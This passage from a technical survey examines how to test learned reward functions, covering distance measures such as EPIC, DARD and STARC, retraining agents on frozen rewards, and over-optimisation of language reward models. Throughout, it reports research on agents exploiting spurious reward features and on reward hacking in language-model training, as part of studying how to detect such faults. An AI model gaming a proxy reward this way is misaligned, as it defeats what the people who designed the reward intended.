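| AIRL, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Returns closer to zero are better. The reference reward's distance from itself is slightly above zero because the method estimates distances from samples.

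The distances clearly separate the two rewards that work from the two that fail. The order is the same under all three coverage distributions, and no learned reward's distance varies by as much as a factor of two. The distances also predict the results with the wall moved, although all the transitions used to measure them came from the original maze. However, both failing rewards already failed in the original maze, so training new agents there would have revealed the same failures. The experiment does not show that EPIC can predict a failure that appears only after the environment changes.

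Small differences in distance predicted performance less well. The comparison reward was two to three times as far from the reference as the regression reward, but agents trained on it did better when the wall was moved, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. They also did better in that test than agents trained on the reference reward itself, which suggests that some of the variation came from training. In simulated assistive-robot tasks, EPIC has ranked rewards in the wrong order.

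EPIC is fast, however. In a simpler task, a rough version made 25 comparisons between rewards in 17 seconds, whereas training agents on those rewards would have taken more than four hours.

Gleave and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which correlates the total returns that two rewards give to whole runs. Shaping can distort the result when runs start in different places. In one such task, this method gave a distance of 560 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave less than 1. In PointMaze, its results also depended more on coverage than EPIC's did. It measured the state-only AIRL reward as 22 times as far from the reference as the comparison reward under random coverage, but only about 1.5 times as far under expert coverage.

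### Good agents with bad rewards

AIRL trains an agent while it learns a reward. Its two agents in PointMaze did about as well as agents trained on the reference reward, with returns of −5.4 for the one trained alongside the state-only reward and −5.1 for the other. But new agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards did much worse, with returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

Anyone who judged the rewards by the agents that came with them would have accepted both. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions those agents made, but not on the different transitions a new agent makes while learning. EPIC detected the problem without training an agent. The reward that scored states and actions had distances that were all above 707, which means it was negatively correlated with the reference.

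Luck in training is an unlikely explanation, because Gleave and colleagues ran AIRL five times and kept the run with the highest reference return, which should have favoured AIRL.

### A mirage outside the coverage

Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward called Mirage to make distance measures fail. It is identical to the reference reward except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the true goal. This state is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall, and not near the best route to the goal.

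Agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4 in the original maze and −29.1 with the wall moved, about as bad as the worst learned reward. The EPIC distance depended almost entirely on coverage:

| Coverage | Mirage | Regression reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 17.0 | 35.8 |
| Expert behaviour | 0.05 | 33.7 |
| Mixture | 397 | 26.1 |

Under random coverage, Mirage seemed closer to the reference than any learned reward. The random policy rarely reached the mirage, which also made the estimate unstable, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 35. Under expert coverage, Mirage's distance from the reference was the same as the reference's distance from itself. A tester using either coverage distribution would have picked Mirage as the best reward available.

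The mixture exposed it because the expert policy often moved the point around the wall and the random policy then moved the point off the route. Neither policy alone did both often enough to expose it.

EPIC therefore misses a spurious reward outside the coverage, however large it is. It only correlates scores on the transitions it receives and does not search for transitions where the learned reward is unusually high. Training an agent does involve such a search, which is why agents trained on Mirage performed very badly even though its distance was almost zero. But the rollout method has a similar limit. Gleave and colleagues point out that any black-box test of a reward is informative only about the transitions it visits.

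### Choosing the coverage distribution

Sampling more widely does not necessarily help. Gleave and colleagues repeated the measurements with four deliberately poor coverage distributions:

| Coverage | Regression | AIRL, states only | Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and actions from random behaviour, shuffled | 128 | 573 | 42.4 |
| States drawn independently of each other, giving impossible jumps | 398 | 541 | 0.06 |
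| Random behaviour inside a tiny square away from the goal | 705 | 713 | 0.03 |
| A policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal | 206 | 710 | 0.05 |

The independently drawn states covered a great deal of space but missed Mirage almost completely, because most of the sample consisted of jumps no agent could make and very little of it fell near the mirage.

Coverage that is too narrow can also make a good reward look bad. Inside the tiny square, the regression reward scored 705, as if it were unrelated to the reference, yet agents trained on it did almost as well as those trained on the reference. This is probably because the reference reward hardly varies within such a small area, so small errors in the learned reward dominate the correlation.

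Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, and a mixture of expert and random behaviour worked best in their tests. This mixture is harder to get in practice because they trained their expert policy on the reference reward, which is usually missing outside experiments. A tester could instead use human demonstrations and add random deviations, but a spurious reward could still lie where neither the demonstrations nor the deviations reach.

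### When impossible transitions hide a good reward

EPIC's standard form includes rewards for jumps between randomly paired states. This did little harm in PointMaze. Wulfe and colleagues explain that the reference reward there depended only on the current state and action, so the learned rewards depended little on the next state.

"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" compares DARD with EPIC in two tasks where the next state matters more. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a series of goals while avoiding moving balls. When EPIC pairs two states at random, all the balls jump to new places at once. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm has to bring its tip to a target, and random pairing makes the joints jump.

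The researchers trained one reward by regression and one from comparisons. They trained a second regression reward on shuffled transitions like those EPIC uses, so that its training data included impossible jumps. The distances below use random coverage.

| Task | Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return of trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Regression | 690 | 28.4 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Regression, shuffled | 14.4 | 12.3 | 11.9 |
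| Bouncing Balls | Comparisons | 697 | 110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Regression | 182 | 49.7 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Regression, shuffled | 27.3 | 30.9 | 80.4 |
| Reacher | Comparisons | 165 | 63.5 | 32.8 |

Agents trained on the reference reward scored 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher. In Bouncing Balls, all three learned rewards produced better agents than the reference did, probably because they included helpful shaping. Yet the ordinary regression reward had an EPIC distance of 690 from the reference, almost as high as an unrelated reward would have. Training on shuffled transitions reduced the distance to 14.4, which shows that the impossible jumps caused the high figure.

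The size of the effect in Bouncing Balls is partly due to the experiment's design. Wulfe and colleagues gave the reward network features they had chosen to be vulnerable to such jumps, including squared distances between the balls' old and new positions. In Reacher, the network received only the raw state, action and next state, and the gap between the ordinary and shuffled regression rewards was much smaller.

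In Reacher, EPIC placed the comparison reward slightly closer to the reference than the regression reward, although agents trained on the comparison reward did far worse. The two distances differ by only about 1.5 standard errors over five runs, so EPIC effectively did not distinguish the good reward from the bad one. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, with a difference of almost five standard errors. But it would be hard to predict from its distances, 49.7 for the regression reward and 63.5 for the comparison reward, that the first produces a competent agent and that agents trained on the second lose more than half the return.

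There is also no fixed threshold for an acceptable distance. A DARD distance of 63.5 was associated with failure in Reacher, while a distance of 110 was associated with success in Bouncing Balls. The distances are more useful for ranking rewards within one task than for deciding whether a single reward is safe to use.

In a broader test in Reacher, Wulfe and colleagues generated 128 rewards by randomly weighting the distance from the target, the size of the arm's movements and a bonus for reaching the target. Rewards with smaller DARD distances generally produced better agents, but some rewards close to the reference produced poor ones. These gave little guidance until the arm reached the target, and training ended before the agents had learned the task. Other rewards produced good agents despite being far from the reference under random coverage. They hardly penalised large movements, which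 are common in random behaviour but matter only briefly to an agent that quickly reaches the target and stays there.

### Where DARD fails

DARD does badly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward. When Wulfe and colleagues applied it to PointMaze, the regression reward had a DARD distance of 195 and an EPIC distance of 14.8. Under expert coverage, the distances were 480 and 34.2.

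The point in the maze moves only a short distance at each step, so its reward barely changes whichever action it takes. Subtracting the rewards of neighbouring transitions therefore leaves mostly noise. EPIC compares each transition with others from across the maze, where the rewards differ much more.

Wulfe and colleagues checked this explanation by making each time step five times as long. The DARD distance fell from 195 to 16.3, and EPIC's fell to 6.3. They had already lengthened the time steps in Reacher and added a bonus for reaching the target, so that nearby transitions would have different rewards. DARD's good results in Reacher therefore come from a task they had adjusted to suit it.

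In most tests, DARD gave nearly the same distances with a learned model of the environment as with the simulator or a simple approximation. The exception was Reacher under expert coverage, where the regression reward's distance fell from 184 to 143. The learned model predicted movements that were too large, so it produced too few of the difficult cases in which the arm is at the edge of the target.

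An error of this kind could hide a serious fault. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that was trained on data with very few collisions and never predicts one. Two rewards that differ only in how they score collisions might then appear equivalent, unless the coverage distribution contains collisions.

### STARC in random environments

Skalse and colleagues tested many distances on a much larger scale, but in small artificial environments with 32 states, 4 actions and random rules for what each action does. They generated 49,152 pairs of random rewards and calculated how strongly each distance correlated with regret, using the best policy for each reward. The correlation was 0.856 for a standard STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. STARC therefore accounted for about 73% of the variance in regret, and EPIC for about 61%.

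These conditions suited STARC, because its distance uses the rules of the environment in which the researchers measured regret, while EPIC is meant to apply to any environment. But using those rules is not enough by itself, since DARD also uses them and did hardly better than EPIC.

The results also depended on the norm, which measures the size of a reward and the difference between two rewards. Using absolute values instead of the squares in the standard versions raised STARC's correlation from 0.856 to 0.873. Combining EPIC's standard form with norms based on the largest single value lowered its correlation to 0.052. STARC's standard form did better than EPIC's in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms the researchers tried.

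Random rewards avoid the main difficulty with learned rewards because they have a definite value for every transition, even impossible transitions. The experiment therefore shows how well the formulas work when the values are known, but it doesn't test how a neural network's errors would affect the results.

Skalse and colleagues also estimated STARC distances in the continuous Reacher task, using hand-written rewards. These distances range from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards should be about 1.41 apart.

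| Reward compared with the reference | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Reference with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| Reference with a second, less valuable target | Small | 1.26 |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negative of the reference | 2 | 1.71 |

The order is right, but the first estimate is badly wrong. A distance of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, but the true correlation is 1. Skalse and colleagues think this happens because the estimate adds up absolute differences, so random errors accumulate instead of cancelling.

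They argue that this is not a fundamental problem for ranking rewards. It still makes it hard for a tester with only one learned reward to judge whether that reward is good enough, because a perfect reward would also score about 0.9. The reward with the second target is especially relevant to spurious features, since it rewards the agent for going somewhere irrelevant as well as to the real target. Its estimated distance was closer to the random reward's than to the equivalent reward's.

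### Sparse samples and SRRD

Nyanhongo and colleagues tested SRRD, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, on a 20 × 20 grid and a 20 × 20 version of Bouncing Balls. In each trial, they took a reference reward and a shaped copy of it, sampled transitions from each with a random policy, and measured the distance between the two samples, which should always have been zero. They varied the number of runs from 1 to 2,000 and averaged 200 trials for each comparison.

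SRRD needed fewer transitions than DARD or EPIC to approach zero. Its advantage was greatest when the agent could move only to adjacent squares. In that setting, the runs covered less than 10% of all conceivable transitions, however many the researchers collected. EPIC did almost as badly as a direct correlation that doesn't remove shaping.

The two rewards were always equivalent, so this experiment measured only false alarms, and a distance that returned zero for every pair would have scored perfectly.

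A second experiment tested whether SRRD can also detect differences. Nyanhongo and colleagues created agents that behaved in different ways, obtained several rewards for each, and used the distances to identify which agent a new reward belonged to. They tested seven settings, including the video game StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and more accurate than DARD in 24, but its lead was often small. With hand-written rewards for the hospital records, for example, SRRD was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for EPIC and 57.3% for DARD.

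This shows that SRRD can detect differences between agents. But accurate classification does not show that a reward is correct, because a spurious feature could be one of those differences, or all the agents could share it.

Nyanhongo and colleagues leave language reward models to future work, and suggest distances that would compare them separately on criteria such as bias, safety and reasoning. Shaping should be easier to handle for these models if they score each complete answer once. Apart from scale, the main harmless difference between two models is then a constant added to the scores of all answers to the same prompt, and subtracting each prompt's average score removes it. Coverage would be harder, because the number of possible answers is enormous and a language model in training may find high-scoring answers that the testers never sampled.

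### Changed environments or reliable values

A tester has to decide whether to include transitions that cannot happen in the current environment. Leaving them out avoids unreliable values, but the test can then miss a fault that appears when the environment changes.

In the Bouncing Balls environment, Wulfe and colleagues tested a reward that matched a shaped version of the reference on every possible transition and returned random noise on impossible ones. Its distance from the reference was 0 under DARD and 642 under EPIC. Agents trained on it did well, with a return of 12.2, so EPIC's large distance is misleading as long as the environment stays the same. It would be accurate if the environment changed so that the impossible transitions could occur, and Wulfe and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to treat two such rewards as different.

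For some changes to the environment, the coverage does not need to include impossible transitions. On the grid with the cliff, where a slippery floor changes the best route, EPIC measured a distance of 270 between the two rewards. The rewards differ on steps over the edge, which an agent could take even on a dry floor, so coverage that included bad moves as well as good ones was enough to reveal the difference. Impossible transitions matter when a change allows steps that no action could produce before, as in the one-way door example.

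One remedy is to train the reward on impossible transitions, which lowered the EPIC distance from 690 to 14.4 in Bouncing Balls. But the training labels came from a known reward function, and people would struggle to rate a transition in which every ball jumps across the scene at once.

Skalse and colleagues recommend calculating the distance using the rules of the environment where the agent will work, if the tester knows which environment that is. A tester who is unsure could repeat the calculation for several likely changes, such as a moved wall, a slippery floor or an unlocked door. This limits the comparison to transitions that might happen, although the learned reward may still be unreliable on transitions absent from its training data.

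None of these choices guarantees coverage of a reward like Mirage. The most useful transitions to add come from an agent trained on the learned reward, because that agent goes where that reward is highest. But collecting them requires the training run that distance measures were meant to avoid.

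## Training a new agent from scratch on the frozen reward

Most reward-learning methods already train an agent, but the reward changes during training, so the agent's final behaviour reflects every version it was trained on. The agent may behave well even if training a new one from scratch on the last version would fail, as happened with AIRL in PointMaze.

Relearning removes this history by training a new, randomly initialised policy on the frozen reward. McKinney and colleagues call this new agent the relearner. They call the agent that trained alongside the reward the sampler, because its behaviour supplies the clips that people compare. They accept that someone who only needs a policy for the original environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward. But they argue that the method has then learned a policy and not a reward, because a real reward function should be able to train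 other agents, including ones with a better algorithm or a different architecture.

### Frozen rewards in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of this test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games, using demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of clips less than two seconds long. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons from the game's score. The researchers blanked out the score on the screen so that the reward network could not read it.

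They then froze the reward from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it. The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, although they should have learned more easily without the poor early versions of the reward. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The learned reward rose during training in these three games while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the reward overvalued.

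The original agents sometimes found such loopholes too. But new comparisons kept arriving, so once an exploit became common in an agent's play, the new labels lowered its learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback, and they concluded that continuing feedback is an effective defence in Atari games. The original agent's behaviour is therefore poor evidence of the finished reward's quality, because the reward has been corrected only for the exploits that agent happened to try.

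A low game score does not always mean the reward is wrong. In Montezuma's Revenge, human annotators penalised the character's death, but the game's score did not. An agent that followed the annotators' wishes could lose points, and only a person judging its play would see that it had done what they wanted.

### Better samplers and worse relearners

McKinney and colleagues studied these failures in HalfCheetah, a simulated task in which a two-legged robot must run forwards. They varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each training budget, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each.

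Samplers with more training earned higher true returns, but new agents trained on their learned rewards earned lower true returns. A developer who judged the rewards by the samplers' returns would have chosen the amount of sampler training that worked worst for new agents.

The researchers suggest this happens because a well-trained sampler produces too little bad behaviour. With 8 million training steps, most of the clips in the comparisons showed good running, while with 1 million they ranged more evenly from bad to good. A reward learned from the 8-million-step clips may distinguish good running from slightly better running, but those clips show little of the progress from stumbling to running that a randomly initialised agent has to make first. This remains a hypothesis, and when the researchers repeated the experiment in small gridworlds, more sampler training did not significantly increase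 the failures.

One of these gridworlds has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The sampler mostly stays there, so few comparisons involve the outside room. The reward network's values for the outside room are largely arbitrary, and sometimes an outside square gets a higher value than any inside square.

McKinney and colleagues calculated a near-optimal policy for each learned reward directly, so failed training cannot explain the results. When the reward came from a single network, some new policies did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same in both cases, so testing only the samplers would not have shown the improvement.

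Averaging the networks' rewards helps because the networks make different errors where they have no data. If five errors are independent and equally spread, their average has about 45% (1/√5) of the spread of one, so a mistakenly high reward outside the data is less likely to exceed the real reward inside it. But averaging does not remove an error that all five networks share, such as a reward for the brake light.

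### Accurate rewards that fail when optimised

Tien and colleagues learned rewards from a fixed set of comparisons, with no sampler, so the policies they trained were the first to optimise each reward. They generated the data by running an expert policy that acted at random between 0% and 100% of the time. They compared every pair among 324 runs, 52,326 pairs in total, and tested the rewards on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs.

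| | Reaching a target | Feeding a person | Scratching an itch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen pairs ranked correctly | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of policy trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success of policy trained on reference reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned reward's score for its own policy | 45.0 | 277 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward's score for the reference policy | 3.4 | 124 | 10.3 |

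In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy trained on it above the competent one, so longer training would not have fixed the behaviour.

In the feeding task, the robot should bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Suppose the spoon's position is measured in centimetres from the mouth, with negative values in front of it and positive values behind it. The reference reward falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth. In most of the recorded runs, the spoon approached from the front, where a higher position always means a shorter distance. The learned reward increased with the position, so it ranked almost all the recorded runs correctly. But it also gave a higher reward for positions behind the mouth than for the mouth itself, and the trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the person's head.

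This mistake is fairly easy to infer from the robot's behaviour, but in other tasks it can be hard to tell which feature caused a failure. Tien and colleagues therefore drew saliency maps, which show how much the reward would change if each input increased slightly. In the feeding task, the effect of the spoon's position stayed positive throughout the run, whereas under a correct reward it would turn negative once the spoon was behind the mouth.

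For the arm that spun instead of reaching its target, the map showed that joint speed slightly raised the reward. Fast movement and high reward were weakly correlated in the training data. This small weight made little difference in ordinary runs, but the spinning arm moved so fast that speed added more to its score than reaching the target could. Speed would not have looked important from the map alone, so the researchers also had to plot how much each input varied during the run. Both plots used runs of the trained policy, so the researchers had to train the new agent before they could make either one.

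### Adding and removing inputs

Researchers can also find the feature responsible by removing an input, learning the reward again and training another policy. Tien and colleagues did this with inputs that the reference reward does not use, such as joint angles and speeds. In the reaching task, the policies improved almost linearly as the researchers removed more of these distractors.

Each removal requires training a new reward and a new policy, which adds up to a lot of training when a reward has many inputs. Removing an input also works only if the task can be done without it. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, where the reward had misused an input it needs, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

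Taking away a relevant input can be just as harmful. When the reward network had no information about what happened to the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded in 4% of runs, compared with 97% when the network had all the relevant information. A policy that also lacked this information but was trained on the reference reward succeeded in 99%. The information was therefore necessary for learning the reward, even though the robot could do the task without it.

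Scratching was harder to fix. More data, larger networks, perfect labels and removing distractors all failed to produce a policy that scratched the itch. Performance improved sharply only when Tien and colleagues gave the network an extra input indicating whether the robot had made a successful scratch. They suspect that networks more easily learn a few features that correlate with success throughout a run than a combination of conditions that matters only at certain moments.

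Errors in the comparisons made the policies worse, often in ways the accuracy figures did not reflect. One set of rewards ranked 99.5% of validation pairs correctly but produced worse policies than rewards that were trained on less data and ranked 98.5% correctly.

Tien and colleagues also tried two repairs. They first penalised the agent for leaving the kind of states found in the reward's training data, using a second network to recognise those states. The agent exploited errors in that network too, and its performance fell further. They then collected new comparisons in 50 rounds, each with ten runs of the latest policy, but the reward still produced bad behaviour. In the Atari results, by contrast, continuing feedback prevented persistent exploitation. The two studies used different tasks and algorithms, so it is unclear from them when such feedback is enough.

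### Why EPIC ranked the rewards in the wrong order

The same experiments show how much an EPIC distance depends on its coverage distribution. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned rewards and the reference, first on the kind of data used to learn the reward and then on the states and actions the agent encountered while training on it. These distances are on EPIC's original scale from 0 to 1.

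| Learned reward | Distance on reward-learning data | Distance on policy-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, correct labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Feeding, all relevant inputs | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Feeding, some relevant inputs hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

On the reward-learning data, the reward trained on noisy labels seems closer to the reference than the one trained on correct labels, although it led to much worse policies. On the policy-training data, the order is reversed. The larger network also matched the reference more closely than the smaller one on the reward-learning data, but less closely on the policy-training data.

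The reward with hidden inputs was far from the reference on both kinds of data, so researchers could have used EPIC to reject it before training a policy. But EPIC ranked the other rewards correctly only on data from agents trained on them.

### A bad reward or failed training

Tien and colleagues trained a HalfCheetah policy on a reward learned from 52,326 comparisons. The policy's true return was only 1,237, against 3,447 for the reference policy. It also scored lower under the learned reward, at 191 against 816. Training had failed to find behaviour with a much higher learned reward, so the poor result was mostly a failure of optimisation.

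By contrast, the reward learned from only 780 comparisons wrongly ranked its own policy above the better reference policy, scoring them 1,608 and 1,101 respectively.

The failures that McKinney and colleagues found in HalfCheetah could be of either kind. If a reward guides an untrained agent poorly, the agent may never learn to run, even though good running would score highest. This is a serious fault in a reward meant for training agents from scratch, but it does not show that the reward responds to a spurious feature.

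If people judge the original agent's behaviour to be good, a tester without a reference reward can use it as the good example in the same check. Even if the original agent scores higher than the new one, the reward may still have loopholes that neither agent has found.

Stronger agents may find more flaws in the learned reward. McKinney and colleagues cite earlier experiments with hand-written rewards, in which more capable agents sometimes scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one. A larger agent can therefore exploit a reward that passed a test with a small agent and a short training run.

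### One set of data, different rewards

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) planted spurious features in the data and tested whether new agents would follow them. Their benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, has six tasks on a grid. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recorded runs where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water coincides with success. A learned reward may therefore give points for calm water, which an agent can produce by stopping anywhere.

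Chen and colleagues learned each reward offline, from runs recorded in advance, and then trained a new agent on it. They repeated this five times per task. In one of the water tasks, the agent has to cross a row of lava through a gap. The standard method gave an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8, because some of the learned rewards led agents to the goal and others led them to rely on the spurious feature.

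The same method can produce a good reward in one run and a bad one in the next, so a tester has to examine the specific reward that will be used. The researchers' own method, IMPEC, was more consistent in the lava task, with an average of 17.7 and a standard deviation of 2.0. It asks people to put recorded runs in a complete ranking, and chooses the next run to place by how much the answer should reduce the reward model's uncertainty. IMPEC had the highest average in five of the six tasks, although the statistical evidence for its advantage is modest.

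In the other three tasks, the spurious feature is the position of the goal, the wall that contains the right door, or the colour of a key. These features match the goal in 90% of the training environments, so an agent that, say, goes to the usual position will usually succeed in training. To expose the mistake, Chen and colleagues had to test agents in environments where the goal could be anywhere. In the door task, every method had an average return below 2.

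### Retraining after the environment changes

Researchers can also train the new agent in a different environment from the one in which the reward was learned. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) did this in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced AIRL, to test whether a reward had captured an expert's goal or only the expert's way of reaching it.

In their first task, a point had to reach a goal in a maze. During reward learning, the way round the wall was on the left, and during the test it was on the right. AIRL rewards that scored both states and actions encouraged new agents to take the old path, which the wall now blocked. New agents consistently reached the goal only when they were trained on AIRL rewards that scored states alone.

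Potential shaping can cause this failure. In this example, the corridor and the garden again have potentials of 4 and −2, and there is no discounting, but the start and the end have a potential of 0. A left turn leads to the corridor, worth 10, and a right turn leads to the garden, worth 9.

| | First move | Second move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then corridor | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Right, then garden | −2 | 11 | 9 |
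| After the change: left, then garden | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| After the change: right, then corridor | −2 | 6 | 4 |

Suppose builders swap the corridor and the garden, so that a left turn leads to the garden. A reward that depends only on the current state and action still gives 4 for turning left, although it gave 4 because left used to lead to the corridor. The agent keeps turning left and reaches the worse place. A reward of 10 for being in the corridor and 9 for being in the garden would have led it to turn right.

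Fu and colleagues proved a more general result. If the true reward and the learned reward both depend only on the state, and the learned reward produces the optimal policy in the training environment, then the learned reward stays correct however the environment responds to actions. The proof also requires the states of the training environment to be sufficiently connected. Training on limited data does not guarantee that the learned reward produces the optimal policy. In PointMaze, new agents trained on the state-only AIRL reward failed even in the original maze.

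In the second task, Fu and colleagues changed the agent's body. They learned a reward from a four-legged robot, called an ant, that ran forwards, and then disabled and shrank its two front legs. A policy copied directly from the original robot scored −58.8. A new agent trained on the state-only AIRL reward learned to turn round and crawl with its back legs, and scored 130.3. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the learned reward preserved the goal but produced a much lower-scoring agent.

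These results depend on the implementation. *f-IRL* (2020) ran AIRL on the disabled ant and could not match the performance that Fu and colleagues had reported. *OPIRL* (2021) repeated tests of this kind and found that other methods for learning rewards from demonstrations did not produce near-optimal policies after the structure of the maze changed. A failed transfer can come from the reward-learning method, its code or the new agent's training, and a tester cannot tell which from the return alone.

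### Over-optimisation of language reward models

For language models, the new policy starts as a copy of a model that can already write, because a random network would almost never produce an answer worth scoring. Developers can then train the copy against a frozen reward model and check whether the true quality of its answers keeps improving.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the standard experiment. The researchers used a reference reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised language models against the smaller reward models. The learned score kept rising, but the reference score rose and then fell, a decline called over-optimisation.

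Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true improvement with this method follows

true gain = d(α − βd),

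where α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, and by d = 4 it has disappeared. The researchers chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it made accurate predictions when they went up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

Random errors alone would not necessarily make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues considered a learned score that equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing answers with higher scores then always raises expected quality, but by less than the score rises. If quality and noise have equal variance, expected quality rises half as much as the score. Since true quality eventually fell, the reward models' errors must have had some other structure. Spurious features could have caused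 it, but the curves cannot identify them.

Training the reward models on more comparisons improved the results, although with fewer than about 2,000 they did little better than chance. Penalizing KL divergence did not raise the true score achieved at a given divergence, and had a similar effect to stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding about the penalty may depend on their training settings.

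They found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Once K is well above log M, further optimisation brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reference model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula fitted the results closely, with R² values from 97% to 99%.

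The theory behind the formula treats the quality of each possible answer as independent of the others, so comparing some answers provides no information about the rest. Real reward models do generalise to new answers, and spurious features mislead them when they do. The formula can help a developer decide how long to train, but it does not show what the reward model has learned to reward.

### Whether benchmark scores predict the trained model

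Because a full training run is expensive, developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark, which measures how often it picks the better answer. This works only if the scores predict what happens in training. In 2024, Frick and colleagues found that among the leading reward models on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, those with higher scores tended to produce worse language models.

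Its successor, *RewardBench 2*, tests whether reward models can pick the correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores predicted results in best-of-16 sampling well, with a correlation of 0.87. The sampling tests covered tasks such as mathematics, coding and following instructions.

The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. The researchers trained a language model with 17 different reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on the test tasks, and a comparable model trained directly on the preference data, without a reward model, averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same performance, close to 60.3. When the reward model came from a different family of models or had trained on different prompts, performance dropped sharply, and some of the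 highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the language model. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

Best-of-16 sampling stays close to the original model, with a KL divergence of about 1.8 by the formula Gao and colleagues used. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n sampling but can make reinforcement learning slow.

A reward model's benchmark score also depends on who wrote the answers being ranked. Razin and colleagues trained one of their reward models solely on a standard collection of other models' answers. It correctly ranked 76% of pairs from that collection but only 59% of pairs written by the language model it was going to train. Another, trained solely on that language model's own answers, correctly ranked 63% and 66% respectively. A benchmark made of other models' answers would favour the first, but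 reward models of that kind worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

Across six reward models, accuracy on the language model's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the true improvement after one pass through the training data. The variance of the scores had a correlation of 0.83, and a combination of variance and accuracy had one of 0.94. The correlation for accuracy is negative partly because the six included the perfectly accurate model whose scores the researchers had deliberately squeezed together, and six models are too few for a general rule. But variance and accuracy on the model's own answers are both easy to measure before training starts.

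*RewardBench 2* recommends that developers copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished reward model. This avoids the mismatch between model families. But the results in Confusing Minigrid show that one recipe can produce both good and bad rewards, so developers still have to test the new reward model.

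## Editing an environment by hand to see what the reward responds to

Training a new agent on a learned reward may show that the reward is wrong without showing which feature caused the error. A tester can check a suspected feature directly by changing it in a scene and seeing how the frozen reward responds. This requires no training, but the tester has to guess what to change.

Michaud and colleagues used saliency maps to guess what a learned reward depended on, then checked the guess with hand-made scenes. They examined rewards instead of policies partly because they expect goals to stay simpler than the ways of reaching them. They quote the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can predict the destination without being able to predict the turns.

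### A reward for not seeing the goal

Their first environment was a small grid with a goal block placed at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent moved onto the goal and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a network to predict this reward from two greyscale images, one from before each move and one from after. The training data came from an expert policy and had exact labels, so the task was easier than learning from human comparisons.

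The agent hides the goal when it stands on it, so the true reward depends on both images. The first shows where the goal is, and the second shows whether the agent has covered it. But the saliency map showed that the network responded mainly to the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a simpler rule, which gives 1 if no goal is visible after the move and 0 otherwise. The two rules agree throughout the training data because the goal disappears only when the agent covers it.

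They tested the guess with three transitions that could not occur in the original environment.

| Edit | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
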